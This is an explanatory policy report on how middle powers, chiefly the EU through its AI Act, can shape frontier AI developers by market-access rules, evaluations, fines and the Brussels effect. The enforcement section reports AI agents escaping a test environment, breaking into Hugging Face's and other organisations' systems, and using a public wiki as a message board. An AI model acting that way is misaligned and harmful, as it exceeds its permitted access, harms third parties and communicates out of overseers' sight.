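# How middle powers can influence frontier AI development without confronting the United States or China

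## What are middle powers, and what could they influence?

In writing about artificial intelligence, a middle power is a country or bloc other than the United States and China that has no company training the most capable AI models, but has a market, institutions or industrial assets that such companies care about. Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea are usually included, as is the European Union, which counts as a single power because it makes one set of AI rules for 27 countries.

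The term "middle power" is older than AI, and scholars of international relations have never agreed on what it means. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that definitions have drawn on economic and military strength, regional influence, conduct in international bodies, and even whether a country's diplomats call it a middle power. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly. In 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht applied it to "most advanced economies that are not the US or China", and gave Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea as examples. India is not usually classified as an advanced economy, so he seems to have used the category loosely. He was asking how such a country could share in the growth that AI brings and keep some bargaining power, which depends on its wealth and industry. *The Race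 Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment and the Foundation for American Innovation, similarly describes middle powers as countries that have "significant institutional and industrial capacity" but cannot develop frontier AI.

Schwab and colleagues define middle powers by position rather than wealth. A middle power hosts no frontier developer and cannot regulate a model at the moment of its creation, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it "purchase over how models are deployed and what their developers must demonstrate". They were studying who is writing rules for AI models and what those rules require, and a definition by wealth would have excluded Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model providers in their sample. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, instead identifies "technological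 swing states", which combine technical capacity with the freedom to manoeuvre between the United States and China.

A country's position is the better guide to its influence over developers, because that influence depends on whether it has something a developer wants. A populous country of modest income may have such a thing when a small rich country does not.

### Who hosts a frontier developer?

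A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. These frontier models are a subset of general-purpose AI models, a term from the EU's AI Act of 2024 for models that can do many different tasks competently and that companies can build into many products. General-purpose models include the model behind a chatbot but not one that only reads X-rays.

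Legislators need a test they can apply, and they usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26. Schwab and colleagues adopt California's threshold and use outside estimates of compute as of 30 July 2026 to decide which countries have a developer above it.

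By that test, France and Canada are still middle powers. Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the compute threshold. The threshold is crude because compute measures the effort that went into a model and only roughly how good it is. Mistral could cross it with one large training run, and France would then no longer count as a middle power, despite not having gained much independence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Mistral as increasingly reliant on Nvidia's hardware and on financing and customers from Microsoft.

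Britain is the harder case because Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but is owned by Google. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, counts DeepMind's models under Google. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is likewise with Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Under it, DeepMind gives "priority technical access" to its frontier models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The agreement is voluntary and has no legal force. A few months earlier, 60 British lawmakers had already signed a campaign group's letter accusing DeepMind of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety evaluation it had promised, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety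 commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025).

Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) distinguishes the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the work happens. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Companies with headquarters in Vietnam hold one position, while four recorded activities take place there. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection establishes government control by itself. Parliament could presumably pass a law about what DeepMind's staff do in London, but so far it has not. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding British provisions that bear on general-purpose AI, all in statutes on online safety and on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the provider of a model. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted in its *Regulatory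 Outlook* that the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's bills for the session, contained no plans for further AI regulation. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) treats Britain as a middle power. That seems right, though Britain has a possible legal hold on a frontier developer that Japan and Brazil lack.

### How uneven is the balance?

The gap is easiest to see in computing power. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. Ownership figures put China, as well as the middle powers, far behind the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta,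 Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. The United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models, according to a chart that Dror Poleg drew from Epoch's database in August 2026.

Investment follows a similar pattern, except that the United States is also far ahead of China. Brookings cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion in American private investment in AI in 2025, against a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding. The same five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. In July, the European Commission opened a tender for the EU's programme of AI "gigafactories". The programme aims for a total of about €30 billion in public and private money, roughly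 a twentieth of what the five companies may spend in 2026 alone.

Stanford HAI counted 50 notable model releases from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France and the United Kingdom had one each. South Korea's science ministry, using a later version of the same list, counted 59, 35 and eight for the first three countries. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier" (a model can qualify by being widely cited), so these counts probably overstate the middle powers' share of frontier models.

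Middle powers do, however, have customers. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), and the EU alone has some 450 million inhabitants. Analysts disagree about how much influence this provides. Brookings holds that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. Leicht agreed that the size of Europe's economy had long made companies accept the cost of its rules, but thought in 2025 that it had recently begun to lose this effect.

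Middle powers also have AI talent and key parts of the chip supply chain. The United States has more AI talent than any other country, but Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, and lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML print the circuits on those chips. Europe, Japan and South Korea together supply optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory that American technology companies depend on. Several of these are chokepoints, stages of the supply chain that few countries control and others cannot quickly replace.

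### Who has authority over a model, and when?

A model passes through roughly four stages, and the governments with a say over it change along the way.

Development starts with training, when the developer runs vast amounts of data through thousands of chips and then tunes the result. Schwab and colleagues stress that a model acquires its capabilities at this stage and that every product built on it inherits them. In their example, training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children, which may then appear wherever people can use the model. Legal authority over training lies with the country where the developer has its headquarters and, to some degree, with the country where the data centre is located. For nearly all frontier models, that means the United States (including states such as California) or China. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy,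 Can Countries Stay Neutral?* therefore says that policy made in such places has "outsized leverage over the entire world".

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model before anyone outside can buy it, perhaps to write software or to help build its successor. Some models never go past this stage. Only the home government can give the developer orders at this point. Nothing has crossed a border, so a foreign government has no sale to attach a condition to, and it may not know that the model exists.

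Once a developer releases a model, either as a service or by publishing its trained parameters for anyone to download, it is offering something in many countries, and each of them can set terms. The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models take effect at this point. The developer's home government also keeps its authority. In June 2026, the US government directed the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, though it later lifted the order. A customer in Tokyo or Berlin therefore depends on both its own government and the developer's.

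Finally, banks, hospitals, software firms and private individuals use the model. At this stage, the country where they are located has most of the authority, and most of the rules middle powers have written so far apply here. Schwab and colleagues found duties on companies that deploy AI, public bodies that buy it, online platforms, and firms that are already regulated. A financial supervisor can forbid a bank to let a model approve loans, but it cannot change what the model is able to do.

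The rules that matter most for influencing developers take effect at release but concern what happened earlier. If a government makes safety testing a condition of sale, the developer has to test its model before selling it, wherever its computers are, and may have to change the model if the results are bad. Such rules are almost the only way a middle power's law can affect training in another country, but they are rare. Schwab and colleagues found almost no rules that apply to a model's developer before release, outside EU law and South Korea's AI Framework Act.

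### Two families of lever, and the line at confrontation

A market-access rule sets out what a developer must do before or while it offers a model in a country, wherever it built the model. A developer that doesn't comply could lose its customers there, so the rule's influence depends on how much the developer values those customers and whether it can comply by doing extra paperwork for that market without changing the model.

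The other family of levers is information about risks. A government tests models, or persuades developers to disclose what they know, and passes the findings to the public, other governments or the company itself. This requires no power to punish anyone. It works when someone with authority over training, either a company's managers or its home government, learns of a danger and decides to act. Britain's AISI tests DeepMind's models, and its *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also describes sharing data and research. Middle powers have so far found information easier to pursue than obligation. Schwab and colleagues conclude that where middle powers deal with models directly, they mostly build the capacity to observe them, and that almost none of the evaluating bodies can act on what they find. The two families overlap, since a country can make disclosure a condition of sale.

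Confrontation means trying to stop or cripple another state's AI programme against that state's will. Withholding chip-making equipment for that purpose is confrontation, as are sabotage and sanctions meant to halt the programme. The proposed treaty against superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would also count as confrontation if its members enforced it by such means. A company that dislikes a market-access rule can leave the market and carry on training, but it has no such choice if it cannot get chips. That is why the Dutch government could do American developers far more harm through ASML than through any consumer regulator.

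Analysts disagree about how close a middle power should come to confrontation. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026), argues that leverage at chokepoints is valuable in almost every future it considers, largely because it would make Washington reluctant to cut a country off. Brookings also wants the mutual dependence to be more visible, but says that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not treat their supply positions as "instruments of pressure", because that would invite the confrontation they hope to avoid. The two positions are fairly close, since a government can control a chokepoint and make sure Washington knows it without ever restricting supply.

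Even measures that avoid direct confrontation may provoke the United States or China. A rule that officials in Brussels regard as ordinary product safety can look to Washington like an attack on American companies, or to Beijing like a pretext for shutting out Chinese ones. Brookings expects an American reaction even to a carefully framed scheme in which middle powers pool their purchasing and computing power. It suggests that Washington might put conditions on exports of advanced chips or use security relationships to discourage countries from joining. That scheme would not tell American developers how to train or test their models, and a market-access rule that did would probably meet at least as much resistance.

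## How do the EU's rules bind a developer based abroad?

The EU has gone further than any other middle power in setting market-access rules for AI models. The AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", the company that develops the model and offers it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties apply wherever the company is headquartered. They begin once the company offers the model in the EU, and the Act defines this broadly.

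### What counts as placing a model on the market?

A company takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act when it places a model on the EU market, even if it has no office, server or employee in Europe. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. A free chatbot can therefore count, and so can a file of trained parameters that anyone may download. Access through an API, which lets business customers' own software send requests to the developer's model, also counts.

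Some developers never sell a model separately and only build it into their own products. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says this normally counts as placing the model on the market. There is an exception for purely internal use, but only if the internal process isn't essential to a product or service for others, the use doesn't affect people's rights, and the model doesn't carry systemic risk. A frontier model fails the last condition however the company uses it. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act also excludes research and development before a model comes to market. Lawyers disagree about where that exclusion ends.

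Many European companies adapt American models for their own purposes, but the European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a new provider only in exceptional cases. Its guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a modification that uses a third of the computing used to train the original model. A German insurer that tunes an American frontier model on its own claims records will use far less than that, so the provider's duties stay with the American developer, which is also the only company that knows how it trained the model.

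A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative inside it, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials a contact in the EU, but the representative can't make the developer change anything.

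The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

### Which models carry systemic risk?

The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold for presumed systemic risk, 10^25, is a hundred times higher.

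Engineers usually estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold, but 20% more parameters would put it over.

A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to present a systemic risk. The provider can contest this, but it must show from what the model can actually do that it doesn't present such a risk, as the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, according to the text of Article 51 in Prighter's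 *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. That power matters for developers who get strong results with little computing, as several Chinese companies have.

Providers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. A company usually knows the size of a large training run before starting it, so the Commission could receive the notice while the model is still in training. This is one of the few ways a foreign regulator might learn of a frontier model before its release.

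### What must a provider do?

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under Article 53, which the European Commission publishes in a consolidated version of July 2026:

- It keeps technical documentation, covering the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and hands it to the AI Office on request.
- It gives companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do.
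- It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the wishes of rights-holders who have opted out of data mining.
- It publishes a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Compliance has been patchy even with these fairly light duties. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* describes disclosures from several major companies as vague. The phrase "sufficiently detailed" is open to interpretation, and a developer facing copyright lawsuits has good reason to disclose as little as it can.

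Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models only, and these are the duties that affect how a developer works. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including risks from the model's development as well as its sale or use. It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". Finally, it needs adequate cybersecurity, which according to Nemko Digital, a compliance firm, covers the physical infrastructure as well as the model. An American developer therefore has a duty under EU law to secure buildings in Texas or Virginia.

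None of these duties requires a provider to get a licence before selling a model in the EU. The provider decides whether the model is safe enough to sell, and the AI Office can question that decision afterwards. By contrast, a drug manufacturer can't sell a new medicine in the EU until a regulator has approved it. The AI Act is less strict with models, and its effect on developers depends heavily on how specific the duties are and whether anyone checks that developers meet them.

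### What does the Code of Practice add?

Article 55 is short, and phrases such as "state of the art" give engineers little guidance. The Code of Practice adds the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55.

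A company that follows the safety and security chapter first writes a framework setting out how it will test its models, how much risk it will accept and what it will do as capabilities grow. For each model, it then examines at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Fortune (2026) quoted the same four from the Commission's announcement when enforcement began. The company tests the model, compares the results with its own limits, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It explains its reasoning in a model report for the AI Office. It must normally also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

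The chapter also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that the model was involved.

The Code's weak point is that each company sets its own limits for acceptable risk. The AI Office can object that a limit is too loose, but the Code contains no common numerical threshold or list of forbidden capabilities that would settle the dispute.

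Most Western frontier developers signed the Code. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

Refusing to sign the Code doesn't remove any duty. Under Article 53, a provider that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, and Article 55 applies the same rule to models with systemic risk. Meta therefore has the same obligations as Google but must make its own case that it has met them. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to their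 models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

Signing the Code doesn't give a company immunity either. The Act presumes that providers comply if they follow a harmonised standard (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request), but it doesn't extend that presumption to the Code. Signatories get the more modest benefits of an accepted way to show compliance and a requirement that the Commission take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies probably signed mainly because the Code resembles the safety frameworks that several of them had already published, so signing required little extra work. That resemblance also makes it hard to tell how much the Code has changed what they do.

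### The enforcement ladder

For the first year, the Commission could ask providers to cooperate but couldn't punish them. EUbusiness reported in 2025 that the AI Office would work closely with providers, especially signatories of the Code, and that its enforcement powers would follow on 2 August 2026. Only the Commission has these powers, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so a developer deals with one regulator rather than 27. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed other parts of the Act, left these powers in place.

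The Commission's mildest enforcement power is in Article 91, which lets it require providers to hand over the documentation they have to keep and any other information officials need to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power and the power to evaluate models as the core of the AI Office's investigative authority.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, "including source code". The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first exhausting its requests for information. Before demanding access, it can hold a "structured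 dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards.

Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the general duties and the duty to have a representative), to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may again hold a structured dialogue first, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Most cases that get this far will probably end with such commitments, since they spare both sides a court case.

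Under Article 93, the Commission can call for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model contains only the general condition that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the article requires more evidence to ask for a better safeguard than to take the model off the market. A court would surely still expect strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. But the text leaves room for quick action in an emergency, when a full evaluation would take too long.

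### How large can a fine be?

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

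Take two invented developers, a large one with turnover of €20 billion and a small one with €300 million.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €20 billion | €300 million |
| 3% of turnover | €600 million | €9 million |
| Fixed amount | €15 million | €15 million |
| Maximum fine | €600 million | €15 million |
| Maximum as a share of turnover | 3% | 5% |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for firms above that level and €15 million for firms below it. The fixed amount is a larger share of turnover for smaller firms, so a start-up with sales of €15 million could in theory lose a year's revenue. But the fine must also be proportionate, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

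Freshfields reads "turnover" as that of the whole corporate group, so the maximum fine for a Google model would depend on all the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, including advertising. A developer that sells little except AI faces a much lower maximum for the same breach. If it's growing quickly, the maximum is also low relative to its current revenue, because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover.

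Before fining anyone, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The provider can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A large case could easily take years.

Recalls are also backed by fines. Article 93 uses the word "requesting" for such measures, and the penalty the Act specifies for refusing is a fine under Article 101. Suppose the large firm earns a quarter of its revenue, €5 billion a year, in the EU. The maximum fine of €600 million equals about six weeks of those sales. A company that cared only about the money might pay the fine rather than withdraw its main model. It would probably still comply, because refusing would invite further fines and scare off customers such as banks and public bodies. The main pressure on a developer is therefore the threat of losing European business, and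 the fine is fairly small by comparison.

### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

In July, shortly before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported similar incidents involving three organisations. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, reports that the Commission was already in talks with both developers two days before its powers began. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Gao (高, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes him and describes three channels that the Commission opened in August, for complaints from the public, for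 companies that build on others' models, and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be important because staff at a developer may know about an incident weeks before anyone in Brussels does.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the questions were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He is a lawyer whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers, so he saw the process from the companies' side and has a commercial interest in their taking it seriously. He says the AI Office had been "very cooperative" until then, but now expected companies to have worked out whether their models met the criteria, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another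 way to comply. Providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55.

The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, and described them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier said some requests concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency.

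This first round was less tough on frontier developers than the number of requests makes it look. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact, and the Commission wouldn't confirm whether either had received a request. So the August requests mostly sought information about providers the AI Office didn't yet know well, which is sensible for a new regulator but puts little pressure on the companies with the most capable models.

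On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, but Regnier wouldn't say when. Cornelißen notes that the date matters because OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. The Code might have required a report within days, depending on how officials classify what the agents did.

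On 11 September Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen writes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. He considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. Regnier described what the law allows and set no deadline or condition, so a developer's lawyers would have read his remark as little more than a warning.

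By October the AI Office had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report this. Its main finding, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), was that the AI Office had read the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts doubted that the Act covers incidents during testing, so the companies may yet contest the AI Office's right to make the requests.

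The Commission asked more questions in November. According to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the two companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. They also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The question about changed practices comes close to what a middle power wants to influence. The Commission hasn't published the answers.

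Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the official response that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. After four months, the Commission was still at the lowest level of enforcement with the two developers it had questioned most closely, and it had announced no fine or recall against anyone.

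The EU has obtained some cooperation from developers without escalating enforcement further. By 10 September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. Developers seem to take the AI Office seriously enough to answer it and file reports. But Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before August, when no EU body could yet compel it to, and there is no public example of a developer changing how it trains or tests a model because the Commission told it to.

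### Can the AI Office use its powers?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament who had asked about capacity that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Agence Europe reported. The two figures probably describe roughly the same people. That makes about one specialist for each company that received a request in August, and those specialists also have to read model reports, follow incidents and prepare evaluations.

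Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for strong enforcement, found the planned staffing and budget inadequate. According to Lawfare's summary, the think tank recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the present number. Given its aims, Pour Demain was likely to ask for more, but the gap is wide enough that even a much lower estimate would leave the AI Office short.

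A small staff limits some enforcement steps more than others. A few dozen people can send requests for information, read the replies and notice evasive answers. The company has to do the work of answering, and it can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Office sent more than 30 requests within a month of gaining its powers, even though it was August, when much of Brussels is on holiday.

Evaluations are more demanding, because testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities takes rare skills and the results go out of date with each new version. Article 92 allows the AI Office to appoint outside experts, ENISA already provides support, and the Commission has put out a tender for technical help with AI safety, which it says includes a part on evaluating agents. With that help, the AI Office could probably examine one or two models thoroughly at a time, but it couldn't monitor every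 systemic-risk model on the market.

The EU is weakest at checking what companies tell it about things that only they can see. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and the French centre CeSIA argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. Uuk's newsletter, which summarises the letter, is published by the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for stricter rules. The argument holds up regardless, because officials can use an API to test how a model behaves, but not to check whether the company ran the tests it describes or left out the worst results. They would need internal records for that, and people who know what to look for in them.

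Orders to restrict or recall a model require fewer technical staff but more political courage. The AI Office can carry out an evaluation, but under Article 93 the Commission decides on measures, and it has to consider American retaliation. Legal experts already question how far its powers extend. Withdrawing a leading model would also cut off the European companies that have built products on it, and they would complain at once. Limiting a single version or function would do less damage and be easier to defend in court, so the Commission's first order, if it issues one, will most likely take that form.

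## Does a rule in one market change the model sold everywhere?

A developer that wants European customers must follow the EU's AI Act in Europe, but the Act doesn't require it to treat customers in Kenya or Canada the same way. They benefit if the company decides that a separate version for Europe isn't worth running. Companies in other industries have often made that choice and followed EU rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* (2012).

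The effect is de facto when companies apply EU rules worldwide although no other government has asked them to. It is de jure when other governments adopt similar rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their domestic rivals to bear the same costs. A middle power that hopes to influence American models relies mainly on the de facto effect, since the present US government is unlikely to copy its rules.

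### Bradford's five conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions for the effect. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't move to escape them, such as consumers. And companies must be unable or unwilling to sell different versions of their products in different markets. Otherwise, they comply in Europe and carry on as before elsewhere.

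A market has more influence over a company when it accounts for a larger share of the company's sales. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU directive on recycling old vehicles had little effect on them, while Japanese and Korean carmakers with many European customers adapted. Frontier developers are more like the Japanese and Korean carmakers, because they have many European users. But a developer that is short of chips could leave Europe and use the same computing capacity to serve customers elsewhere, so it would lose less than its European profits.

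Regulatory capacity requires expertise as well as the power to punish. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought the EU's regulatory capacity was generally strong but found its expertise in AI harder to judge. They cited a clause in the Commission's draft AI Act that would have required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible. Such mistakes make compliance more expensive and leaving the market more attractive. The Commission can now fine developers and restrict their models, but it only partly meets the capacity condition because its evaluation unit is so small.

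The EU needs only some duties that other governments don't impose, not the strictest rules in every respect. It has such duties, although American states have narrowed the gap since 2025. Bradford notes that when governments are strict about different things, a company that can't separate its markets may follow a combination of rules stricter than any single government requires.

Frontier AI largely meets the condition that a rule's targets can't move to avoid it. The AI Act's duties depend on where a company offers a model, so moving a training run from Ireland to Texas doesn't affect them. A tax on training would be much easier to escape. Most European customers will also stay where they are, though a multinational could run some of its AI work from an office outside the EU.

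Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, said that her theory relied most on indivisibility, which means that a company cannot follow different rules in different markets, or prefers not to. Sometimes the reason is legal. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, even though American authorities had cleared it. Sometimes the reason is technical, as when Google struggled to isolate the data it collected in Europe. American farmers could grow genetically modified crops for their home market and other crops for Europe, but they would have to keep the two apart from planting to shipping, and some found it cheaper to grow only what the EU allowed. A company may also not want customers elsewhere to think it protects them less well than Europeans. DVDs and working conditions are much easier to divide.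 A film company can encode its discs for each region, and an employer can follow European rules on holidays only in its European offices.

It's less clear that developers need to sell the same version of a frontier model in every market. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the Brussels effect as less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. Much depends on what a particular rule would cost the developer.

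### Stay or leave?

Suppose a developer earns €3 billion a year in profit in one market, and complying with that market's rules would cost €200 million a year. (These figures are invented.) If the developer stays, it keeps €2.8 billion. If it leaves, it loses the €3 billion but could earn some profit by using the freed computing capacity elsewhere. It would leave only if that profit were more than €2.8 billion a year.

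A smaller market has much less influence. A country where the same developer earns €150 million in profit couldn't get it to accept a rule that costs €200 million, but five such countries could do so together. If one compliance effort satisfied all five, the developer would keep €750 million in profit for €200 million in costs, leaving it €550 million better off than if it left. The countries would need a common rule, or at least an agreement to accept each other's paperwork. If each had its own rule costing €200 million, the developer would leave all five. As an example of such acceptance for physical goods, Siegmann and Anderljung cite New Zealand, which has written the CE mark, the EU's label for products that meet its safety rules, into its own regulations.

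### One version or two?

Once the developer has decided to stay, it pays the €200 million whatever it does in other countries, so it only needs to compare the extra cost of keeping a separate version with the extra cost of applying the rule everywhere, including lost sales and slower launches. The table compares these costs for a rule that requires only a confidential safety report and for one that requires a change to training. It also shows what happens if a coalition of other countries, covering half of the developer's remaining sales, adopts the same rule.

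| Extra cost per year (invented) | Safety report | Change to training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a separate version | €10 million | €400 million |
| Apply the rule everywhere | €60 million | €150 million |
| Cheaper choice | Separate version | Everywhere |
| Apply the rule everywhere, after the coalition forms | €30 million | €75 million |
| Cheaper choice, after the coalition forms | Separate version | Everywhere |

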